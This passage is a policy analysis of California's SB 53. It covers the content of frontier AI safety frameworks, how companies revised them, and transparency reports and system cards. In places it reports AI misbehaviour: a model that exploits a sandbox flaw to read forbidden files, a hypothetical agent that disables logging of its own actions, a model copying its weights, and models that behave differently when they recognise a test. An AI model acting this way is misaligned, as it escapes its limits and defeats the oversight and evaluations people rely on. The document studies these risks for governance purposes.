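| **Internal governance:** how it makes sure that staff carry all this out | "Senior leaders oversee safety." | Gives the job to an officer outside the product teams, who reports to the board, and has auditors check the work |
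| **Internal use:** how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | "Employees use our models responsibly." | Lists what AI agents may do unsupervised, and says how the company monitors them and tests whether they can evade the monitoring |

The capability thresholds matter most because they determine when the stronger safeguards apply. The act allows several tiers, so a company can set one threshold for extra monitoring and a higher one for halting a release. Companies already differ on these tiers, on how often they test, and on how large a buffer they leave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A buffer, which SB 53 does not mention, is a safety margin for progress between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 and might gain 10 points before the next test, the company should act at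 40.

SB 53 also does not prevent a company from measuring a model's danger relative to its competitors' models, as several companies do, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company with this kind of relative threshold might count a model as dangerous only if it gives criminals help that no other available model gives. Once one company releases a dangerous model, every company with a relative threshold can release one too. The argument for relative thresholds is that a fixed threshold puts a careful company at a disadvantage without making the public safer, since criminals can use a competitor's model.

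A company that fully describes its mitigations names a safeguard for each threshold and explains what it will do if that safeguard isn't ready. Some companies promise to delete the model's weights in that case, while others promise only to pause development. Even a candid company may have few safeguards to offer against loss of control over a model. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described lines of research for this risk, because nobody has yet established which safeguards work.

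Two of the topics apply to models the public may never see. A company must have a way of reviewing the risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the business, but the act doesn't specify whether "extensively" means use by twenty engineers or by the whole staff. The company must also describe how it handles a model that circumvents oversight, such as a coding agent that turns off logging of its own actions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that developers keep significant discretion over what to report about internal use. Vagueness does more harm here than elsewhere because outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to.

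The security topic covers only "unreleased" model weights. This still includes most commercial models, because customers usually access them through the company's servers and never receive the weights. An open-weight model is no longer covered once the company publishes its weights. The act refers to theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", which plainly includes employees and hackers but perhaps not a model that copies its own weights to another server. METR points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly treats such copying as an insider threat. In California, a company would more naturally address it under the topic of internal use.

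The act requires less disclosure about incidents than an earlier draft did. In July 2025 the Assembly committee described amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, but not to maintain that ability. The enacted list mentions only "identifying and responding to" incidents, so a company can leave shutdown out of its framework.

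A framework must cover updates, including how the company decides which modifications to a model are substantial. A company must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, so one that sets a high bar for "substantial" will publish fewer reports.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises that its filters will stop 99% of expert attempts to get help with a biological weapon, while another promises only "appropriate safeguards". The first company then releases a model whose filters stop 98% of attempts, and the second releases one whose filters stop 80%. The second model gives dangerous help ten times as often, but only the first company has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers will probably advise it to make vaguer promises next time.

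Companies already wrote discretion into their frameworks before the act took effect. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most serious steps, including a pause in development, and found that final authority usually rested with company executives. If a framework lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk, almost any release complies with it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that discretionary language limits what a regulator can enforce.

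Defenders of the act reply that a company can be vague about a topic but can no longer leave it out. Tran (2025) argues in *Governing Frontier AI* that the act makes the practice of a few careful developers mandatory and compels others, such as xAI, to disclose as well. Defenders also argue that the ten common topics make companies easier to compare. If one company commits to four weeks of outside testing, its rivals will struggle to claim that this is impractical. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings.

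The size of the fine also weakens the argument somewhat. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so a company might reasonably make a precise promise and risk the fine in exchange for a better reputation. A fine this small weakens the duty to comply too, although an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it far more than the fine.

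The record before 2026 supports the critics on precision. Companies had been publishing frameworks since 2023 and outsiders had been comparing them, yet the most important commitments were still full of exceptions. The comparisons did show that better frameworks were possible. On SaferAI's scale, the median framework scored 18%, while a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The act seems more likely to make companies cover missing topics than to make their commitments more precise. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make when it implements the law.

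### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that companies must update their frameworks every year, but the statute requires only the review to be annual. A company may conclude that its framework needs no changes, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion.

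If the company makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material". Correcting a job title presumably wouldn't count, but even a one-word change from "will" to "may" probably would, because it turns a commitment into an option.

Suppose a company called Alder has a framework that requires strict safeguards once novices using a model can complete 30% of the steps in a test of biological weapons skills. Novices using its new model complete 36%, and the strict safeguards will take another three months to build. On 1 April 2027, Alder raises the threshold to 50%, and on 5 April it releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

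Alder has until 1 May to publish the new framework and explain the change. The explanation doesn't have to be good. Alder could write that competitors have already released similar models and that it doesn't want to fall behind. But it could not safely cite new research showing that the old threshold was too cautious if no such research existed, because the act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. By 5 April, Alder must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. If the summary includes the 36% score, readers who remember the old threshold can compare the two.

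Alder doesn't have to ask anyone's permission, notify Cal OES of the change or show that a threshold of 50% is safe. It doesn't have to keep the old framework online for comparison either. This is why Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's more favourable view, that under the act commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Both are right about Alder, which can drop its commitment but must do so publicly. That is an improvement on the voluntary system, under which some companies weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

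The timing could still get Alder into trouble. If it had released the model on 31 March, it would have broken the framework then in force, and changing the threshold the next day would not have undone the violation. The release on 5 April is harder to judge if Alder had not yet published the new version. Alder would say that the act gives it 30 days to publish. The Attorney General could answer that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so the old threshold applied until the new one appeared. The text of the act doesn't settle the question, but the Attorney General's reading fits its purpose better, since otherwise a company could operate for a month under rules that nobody outside could see.

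Alder could also have made such a change harder for itself. Its framework has to describe how the company revises the document, and Alder could have promised there to get the board's approval and give the public two weeks' notice of any change. The act doesn't require such a promise, but if Alder had made it, raising the threshold on 1 April without notice would have been a violation. Removing the notice rule would also have required two weeks' notice.

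## What have companies published, and how good is it?

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025, about two weeks before the act took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It named this document, rather than its older Responsible Scaling Policy, as its framework for SB 53.

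xAI followed on 30 December with its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in which xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with the California act. It replaced that text six months later. In the new version, xAI (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI several times and never mentions California.

On 28 May 2026, almost five months after the duty to publish began, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Before then, OpenAI's main safety policy was the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its existing commitments, which the group treated as legally binding (Fortune, 2026).

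The best record for the other large developers is *Silent Revision* (2026), for which Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve companies' safety frameworks. Zhu's list gives titles and dates, but not which document each company regards as its SB 53 framework.

| Company | Latest document | Date | Link to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic designates it |
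| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | OpenAI designates it |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Replaces a version written for the act |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None recorded by Zhu |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 | None recorded by Zhu |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | None recorded by Zhu |
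| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | None recorded by Zhu; older than the act |

All seven companies have published something. Amazon's document is the most doubtful because Amazon wrote it more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. If Amazon is a large frontier developer and has no other framework, that document must cover all ten topics the act requires.

Alibaba and DeepSeek are not in Zhu's collection or among the twelve companies with published policies that METR listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It is unclear whether the act requires either company to have a framework.

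### Three topics compared

OpenAI's framework and xAI's two versions show how differently companies can answer the same statutory questions.

| Topic | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers, described in words, for each of three kinds of risk | Two numerical limits on how a model behaves | Acceptance criteria that xAI mentions but doesn't state |
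| Internal use | Covered "in some cases", for models that get around oversight | A review before "extensive rollout" inside the company | No separate passage |
| Outside assessment | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts | xAI "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted documents | No commitment to outside assessment of catastrophic risk |

OpenAI's capability thresholds are the most informative of the three. Its tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it hasn't yet set any for harmful manipulation, which it also lists as a risk. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline is fixed, a model still reaches the tier even if a competitor has released something similar.

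OpenAI doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it decides what is acceptable through a holistic judgment. An outsider who knew that a model had reached the top tier therefore couldn't work out what OpenAI had to do.

xAI's December thresholds had numbers, though they measured a model's behaviour and not its abilities. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. It was a poor standard, but an outsider could at least have checked it.

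The June version has neither number. In it, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document sets out no tiers. The same phrase appears in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier and does set out tiers. Several other sentences in the two documents match almost word for word.

xAI's revision improved some things. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it lists state-sponsored attackers among the threats its security must address. In December it claimed only to stop "a motivated non-state actor". By Zhu's count, the revision weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10.

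Other companies have loosened their thresholds too. Google's policy once had a threshold for a model that substantially accelerated AI progress ("e.g. 2x") compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example. Meta used to promise not to release a model it rated high-risk. Since April 2026, it has allowed itself to deploy such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

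The act's topic of internal use covers more than evasion of oversight, but OpenAI addresses only evasion, and only in cases it doesn't specify. Its sentence wouldn't cover an employee who misused an unreleased model to plan an attack. xAI's June framework may omit internal use altogether. The closest it comes to addressing the topic is a general promise to proceed with "the use of the model" only if the risks are acceptable, which gives very little detail about how xAI assesses its own use.

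Outside assessment is optional nearly everywhere. Anthropic promises more in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. But Anthropic calls that policy voluntary.

### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain two documents on overlapping subjects. One is a legal framework meant to satisfy regulators in California and Europe. The other is a voluntary policy that describes what the company thinks it should do, which the company can change without following SB 53's rules.

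Each company's voluntary policy and legal framework differ in scope. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its legal framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says the legal document applies the relevant parts of it. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it can apply to a small distilled model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

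When a company's voluntary policy and legal framework differ, SB 53 most clearly enforces the legal framework. Suppose a company promises a month of outside testing in its voluntary policy but says only that it "may" consult experts in its legal framework. If it skips the testing, it has broken its promise but probably hasn't violated its legal framework. The public benefits when the legal framework is the stricter document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its legal framework has no such exception, so OpenAI would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable by its own standard.

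The Attorney General could argue that a company's voluntary policy counts as a framework under SB 53 even if the company doesn't label it as one. The law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policies fit that description. OpenAI has made this argument easier by referring readers of its legal framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. A court could treat that appendix as part of the legal framework.

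Still, the company's designation should probably prevail in most cases. The act requires "a" framework covering ten topics, and a company needs to know which promises it can be fined for breaking. Enforcing the extra promises would also give companies more reason to be vague. But if the designation prevails, a company shouldn't be able to use its voluntary policy to make up for gaps in the legal one. OpenAI's single clause on internal use would then have to meet the act's requirement on that topic by itself.

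SB 53's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, including in voluntary policies. A company could violate the act by claiming in such a policy to run tests it has never run. But a sincere promise doesn't become a false statement if the company later withdraws it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

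Under the old version, if a model required ASL-3 security protections that Anthropic did not yet have in place, Anthropic would not train another model as capable until it did. It would compare the new model with the existing one during training and pause if the new model became as capable. The policy also provided for deleting a model's weights in some circumstances.

Version 3.0 makes delay depend on the competition. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise doesn't require any delay if a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

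Anthropic defended the new commitments as more realistic and said that some risks needed action by the whole industry. This argument has some merit, because if one developer pauses and its rivals carry on, the world may end up with the same dangerous models, built by companies that worry less about the danger. But a unilateral commitment is supposed to withstand competitive pressure, which Anthropic had warned about when it supported SB 53.

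SB 53 probably had no bearing on the decision, because Anthropic had designated a different document as its legal framework two months earlier. Anthropic revised that document on 2 March, and the changelog lists new risk tiers but nothing about pausing. This suggests that the pause was never in the legal framework. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't confirm this on Anthropic's site.

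Anthropic published an explanation of the change that ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but Zhu found that it didn't mention 27 of the revision's 86 significant changes. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another concerned security audits. The old policy called for plans that Anthropic expected to include independent checks of its threat modelling, sample-based audits and tests by renowned experts. Zhu traced this commitment to the legal framework, where it has become a legally binding but much vaguer statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

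An earlier change that weakened Anthropic's pause commitment got less attention. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever it couldn't meet its safety procedures. In October 2024 it changed the policy so that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't yet provide, the company would instead act promptly to reduce the interim risk. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog.

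### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment of quality is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues. They derived 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies on each criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. No company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified.

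The companies had the most room to improve in governance. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and matching the best on every criterion would have given 39%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The low scores are hard to excuse because both practices are standard in other industries.

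Stelling and colleagues based these percentages on whether each commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The standard they used is also demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice. SB 53 doesn't require most of what they measured.

The study is also out of date. It appeared in December 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google's were current. Six of the twelve companies have since revised their frameworks: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver (a South Korean internet company) and xAI. The study did not assess any of the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wrote for SB 53.

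The scores are therefore useful mainly as a baseline from just before the act took effect. Someone could apply the same criteria to today's documents to see whether they have improved. It would be harder to attribute any improvement to California's act, because the European code has similar requirements for many of the same companies.

### What companies say about their revisions

In a September 2026 study, Zhu examined whether a reader could learn what had changed in a framework from the company's own account of the revision. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

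For example, OpenAI added a footnote to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under which models distilled or fine-tuned from a less dangerous model would ordinarily need no extra safeguards. OpenAI left this out of its twelve-item changelog, so Zhu classed the change as silent. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had gone from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve. Zhu classed this as partially announced, because readers learn that the cadence changed but not in which direction.

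Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the company described the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly enough to identify it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only partially | 134 | 34% |
| Not at all | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% silent changes combines the last two rows. xAI made the other four revisions, and Zhu found no account of any of them.

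Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only complete omissions count, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often but are less clear about the direction when they weaken a promise. Zhu doesn't infer that companies mean to hide anything.

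The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases and used Claude models for much of the coding, with no second human coder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed well on what had changed but poorly on whether the company had announced it. The silent share also fell from 64% to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

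The study gives little sign that SB 53 has made revisions clearer. The silent share was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. But this is a weak test of the law, because all five later revisions replaced texts from before the act took effect. One of them was Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy, and another came from Naver, which the act may not cover.

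xAI's revision of June 2026 is a much better test, since the December version was explicitly a framework for SB 53. Removing numerical thresholds looks like a material modification by any ordinary reading, and the act gives a company 30 days to publish a justification for one. If Zhu's search was complete, xAI published none.

Microsoft halved the frequency of its own reviews, citing regulatory obligations. SB 53 and the European code both require a review only once a year, so the legal minimum seems to have weakened a voluntary promise, though this is one small change.

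Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. The best existing practice is to publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for the revision that dropped the pause. Zhu checked one redline from April 2026 and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two of them or left them unclear.

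Anthropic and OpenAI have gone slightly beyond the act by promising, in their legal frameworks, to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Those promises bind them under SB 53. A changelog may not be enough, however. In its June 2026 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying whether the threshold went up or down.

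## What must a transparency report say, and when is it due?

A developer must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Each report covers one model, whereas a frontier AI framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Outsiders can also look in a large developer's report for signs that the company ran the tests it promised in its framework.

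### The two levels of content

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven facts under section 22757.12(c), which AGORA reproduces:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use

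A start-up could provide this information in seven short lines that give no indication of whether the model is dangerous: a web address, an email address, "3 March 2027", "English and Spanish", "text", "general assistance" and "no illegal use".

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
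- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model

Future of Privacy Forum describes the risk summaries as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute imposes them only on large ones.

Three of the four items depend on what the company put in its framework. If a framework requires one test for biological weapons and none for cyberattacks, the company only has to summarise the one test. A vague framework therefore leads to a report with little detail. The exception is the item on outside evaluators, which a company must answer even if its framework promises no outside testing. The company could lawfully answer "none", which would still be informative.

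The act doesn't require a company to disclose how it built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Anthropic didn't disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The statutory list includes none of these, nor does it include training compute, which determines whether the model needs a report at all. The act encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

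Developers don't have to write a separate transparency report. They can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. This suited the leading developers, which were already publishing system cards. The larger document must still include everything the act requires, so a 200-page card that omitted the supported languages would be incomplete.

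### What counts as deploying a model?

The report is due before or when the developer deploys the model. Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the "primary purpose" of that access is to develop or evaluate the model.

| Who gets the model | Deployment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who subscribes | Yes | Third parties can use it |
| A few selected customers, for their own work | Yes | The act sets no minimum number of users |
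| Customers of a product that runs on the model, without direct access to it | Probably | They use the model through the product |
| An outside laboratory that tests it for two weeks | No | The main purpose is evaluation |
| Contract workers who rate its answers for training | No | The main purpose is development |
| A sister company with the same owner | Unclear | The act doesn't state whether an affiliate is a third party |
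| Only the developer's own staff | No | There is no third party |

A limited preview is therefore still a deployment if customers are given the model for real work. For example, Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it thought the model too disruptive to release more widely, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It still published a full system card for the preview in April 2026, with results from expert red teaming and trials of whether the model helped people with dangerous biology. A company that read "deploy" to mean a general release might have waited to publish until the public version came out in June.

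The words "primary purpose" are harder to apply when a customer both uses a model and helps evaluate it. Suppose a hospital uses an unreleased model on its own records for three months and fills in a weekly survey about errors. The developer learns something from the survey, but the hospital mostly wants the work done, so this looks like a deployment. If the developer had instead paid the hospital to run a fixed set of test cases, it would look like evaluation. Calling the programme a "beta" or a "research preview" shouldn't change the answer.

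Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to "a group of testers", with wider access for defenders to follow. Whether such testers are evaluating the model can depend on what they do with it. Those who probe it for weaknesses are evaluating it, but those who use it to secure their employer's network are mostly just using it, even if OpenAI calls them testers. This mattered little here because OpenAI published a card for Astra anyway, but it would matter if a company kept a model in the hands of "testers" for six months.

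A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however heavily its staff rely on it. The company instead describes the model's risks in its confidential summaries for Cal OES.

### When does an update need a new report?

Each large developer's framework sets the criteria for when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The act itself contains no test. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they have only the ordinary meaning of the words to go by.

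A version number doesn't establish whether a release is a new model or a modified version of an existing one. Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 configurations of a "new" model. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the company had "upgraded" Fable and Mythos. If 5.2 is a new model, it automatically needs a report, but if it is a modified version of 5.1, whether it needs one depends on the criteria in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic published a card for both, so the question did not have to be resolved.

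Whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the company compares it with. Suppose Alder, the invented company whose framework sets its own thresholds, treats a model as substantially modified if its score on a weapons test rises by 5 points.

| Version | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last version with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 40 | Report published | Report published |
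| 4.1 | 44 | 4: no report | 4: no report |
| 4.2 | 48 | 4: no report | 8: report due |
| 4.3 | 52 | 4: no report | 4: no report |

If Alder compares each version with the one before it, the score can climb by 12 points without a new report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, version 4.2 needs a report. Both rules use a 5-point threshold, so a reader of the framework could easily miss the difference.

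The Attorney General could object to the looser rule, and the statute's wording supports either side. The duty to report applies to any "substantially modified version", and a court might decide that 12 points is substantial whatever the criteria in Alder's framework. But the Legislature also told companies to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which suggests that it expected their criteria to matter.

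Changes to safeguards are a bigger gap. Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ only in the filters and access rules around them. A company could launch a model with strict filters, describe them in its report, and relax them a month later. Because the weights would be the same, it could argue that it had not modified the model. For the public, that change might matter more than another round of training. A careful company would count a major loosening of safeguards as a substantial modification in its framework, though the act doesn't clearly require this.

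A small update can also trigger the duty to publish a report if it takes a released model past the compute threshold. The updated model is most naturally read as a "new frontier model", even if its abilities have barely changed.

OpenAI has documented some fairly minor updates. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers an update that didn't change the models' version number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI may have published both out of habit, without concluding that the act required them. An addendum can probably satisfy the act if it and the original card together contain everything on the list, so a company could reasonably leave unchanged facts out of the addendum. The addendum would still need to give the new model's release date and summarise any new risk assessments.

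### One system card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, and the seven basic facts take up very little of it. The card also refers to California's act and to Anthropic's legal framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Required item | What the card contains | How well it answers |
|---|---|---|
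| Website | anthropic.com, on the cover | Fully |
| Means of contact | A link to the support page | Fully |
| Release date | The date on the cover, and a statement that each card comes out alongside its model | By inference |
| Languages | Claude is "multilingual" and its quality varies by language | Thinly: the introduction has no list |
| Output | Text only | Fully |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; biology and cybersecurity work by vetted users for Mythos | Thinly |
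| Restrictions | A link to the Usage Policy, and descriptions of what the safeguards block | Adequately, if a link is enough |
| Risk assessments | Long sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, alignment and cyberattacks | In far more detail than a summary |
| Results | Scores, expert ratings and a conclusion for each main threat | In detail, with some judgments hard to check |
| Outside evaluators | A general statement, with particulars spread through the card | Adequately, but hard to piece together |
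| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, access controls, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights | Adequately, with more in other documents |

The lack of detail in these answers is mostly harmless. A Welsh speaker can't tell from the introduction whether Anthropic counts Welsh as supported, but can test the model by typing a sentence. The lack of detail about intended uses matters a little more, because a clear statement of what a model is for would help customers notice when they were using it for something else.

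The results are much more useful. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. But the DNA fragments it designed to evade gene synthesis companies' screening met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic also published the awkward result that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

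Anthropic made two decisions based on this evidence. First, it treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied the matching safeguards. Second, it decided that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The second decision relies heavily on judgments about the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategy and few original ideas, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't check the conclusion by calculation.

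On alignment, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside partner's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity, and the law probably didn't require the company to disclose it.

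The card may omit nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's legal framework covers both, but the card's table of contents has no heading for either. This isn't necessarily a violation, because the act requires summaries only of assessments the company conducted under its framework. If Anthropic saw no need for a new assessment of this model, it had nothing to summarise, though a sentence explaining that would have helped.

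A summary can mislead most easily on the item about outside evaluators. Anthropic writes that it ran most evaluations itself and that outside testers informed its launch decision. METR, which assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, gives a clearer account of what its involvement meant in practice (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. Its main evidence came from Anthropic and consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a small number of its own tests. It drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

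That is a real check, but a much weaker one than "external testing" might suggest to an outsider. The word "extent" in the statute arguably calls for a report to say how long the evaluators had, what they could see, and who controlled the wording. A one-page table with these details for each evaluator would be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes slightly closer to this, with separate headings for the alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

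### Late, missing and disputed reports

No regulator appears to have found a transparency report late or missing since the duty began in January 2026. The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns promises in OpenAI's framework, not a missing report. Several major cards came out on launch day. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Axios reported the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also gives as the release date.

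This is decent evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which published cards before any law required it, but weak evidence about other developers. When a model has no card, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer broke the law, because the model may be below the compute threshold or the update may be too small to trigger the requirement. Outsiders could miss a private preview for three customers altogether.

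No systematic study seems to have scored system cards against the act's list. The best evidence on their quality comes from individual readers, who tend to complain more about the company's reasoning than about missing items. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions about its November model but objected that nobody could tell what result would have put the model over the next biological threshold.

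Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had given two reasons for Mythos 5.1. One was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress attributable to AI. Days before the 5.2 launch, METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate so close to a doubling, with a range that extends well past it, makes a confident "no" hard to defend. The other reason was that the model was nowhere near replacing Anthropic's senior researchers. METR (2026) gives this some support, since it considered Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

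*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a different complaint, that the card gives almost no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural tests and found that in 43% of transcripts the model seemed to recognise a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, good results on those tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

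Neither dispute amounts to a violation of the reporting duty, because the act requires a company to summarise its assessments and results, and a summary of a poorly designed test complies. Anthropic could lawfully have published a two-paragraph summary, which would have been much harder to challenge. Both critics could make their case only because it published more than a summary.

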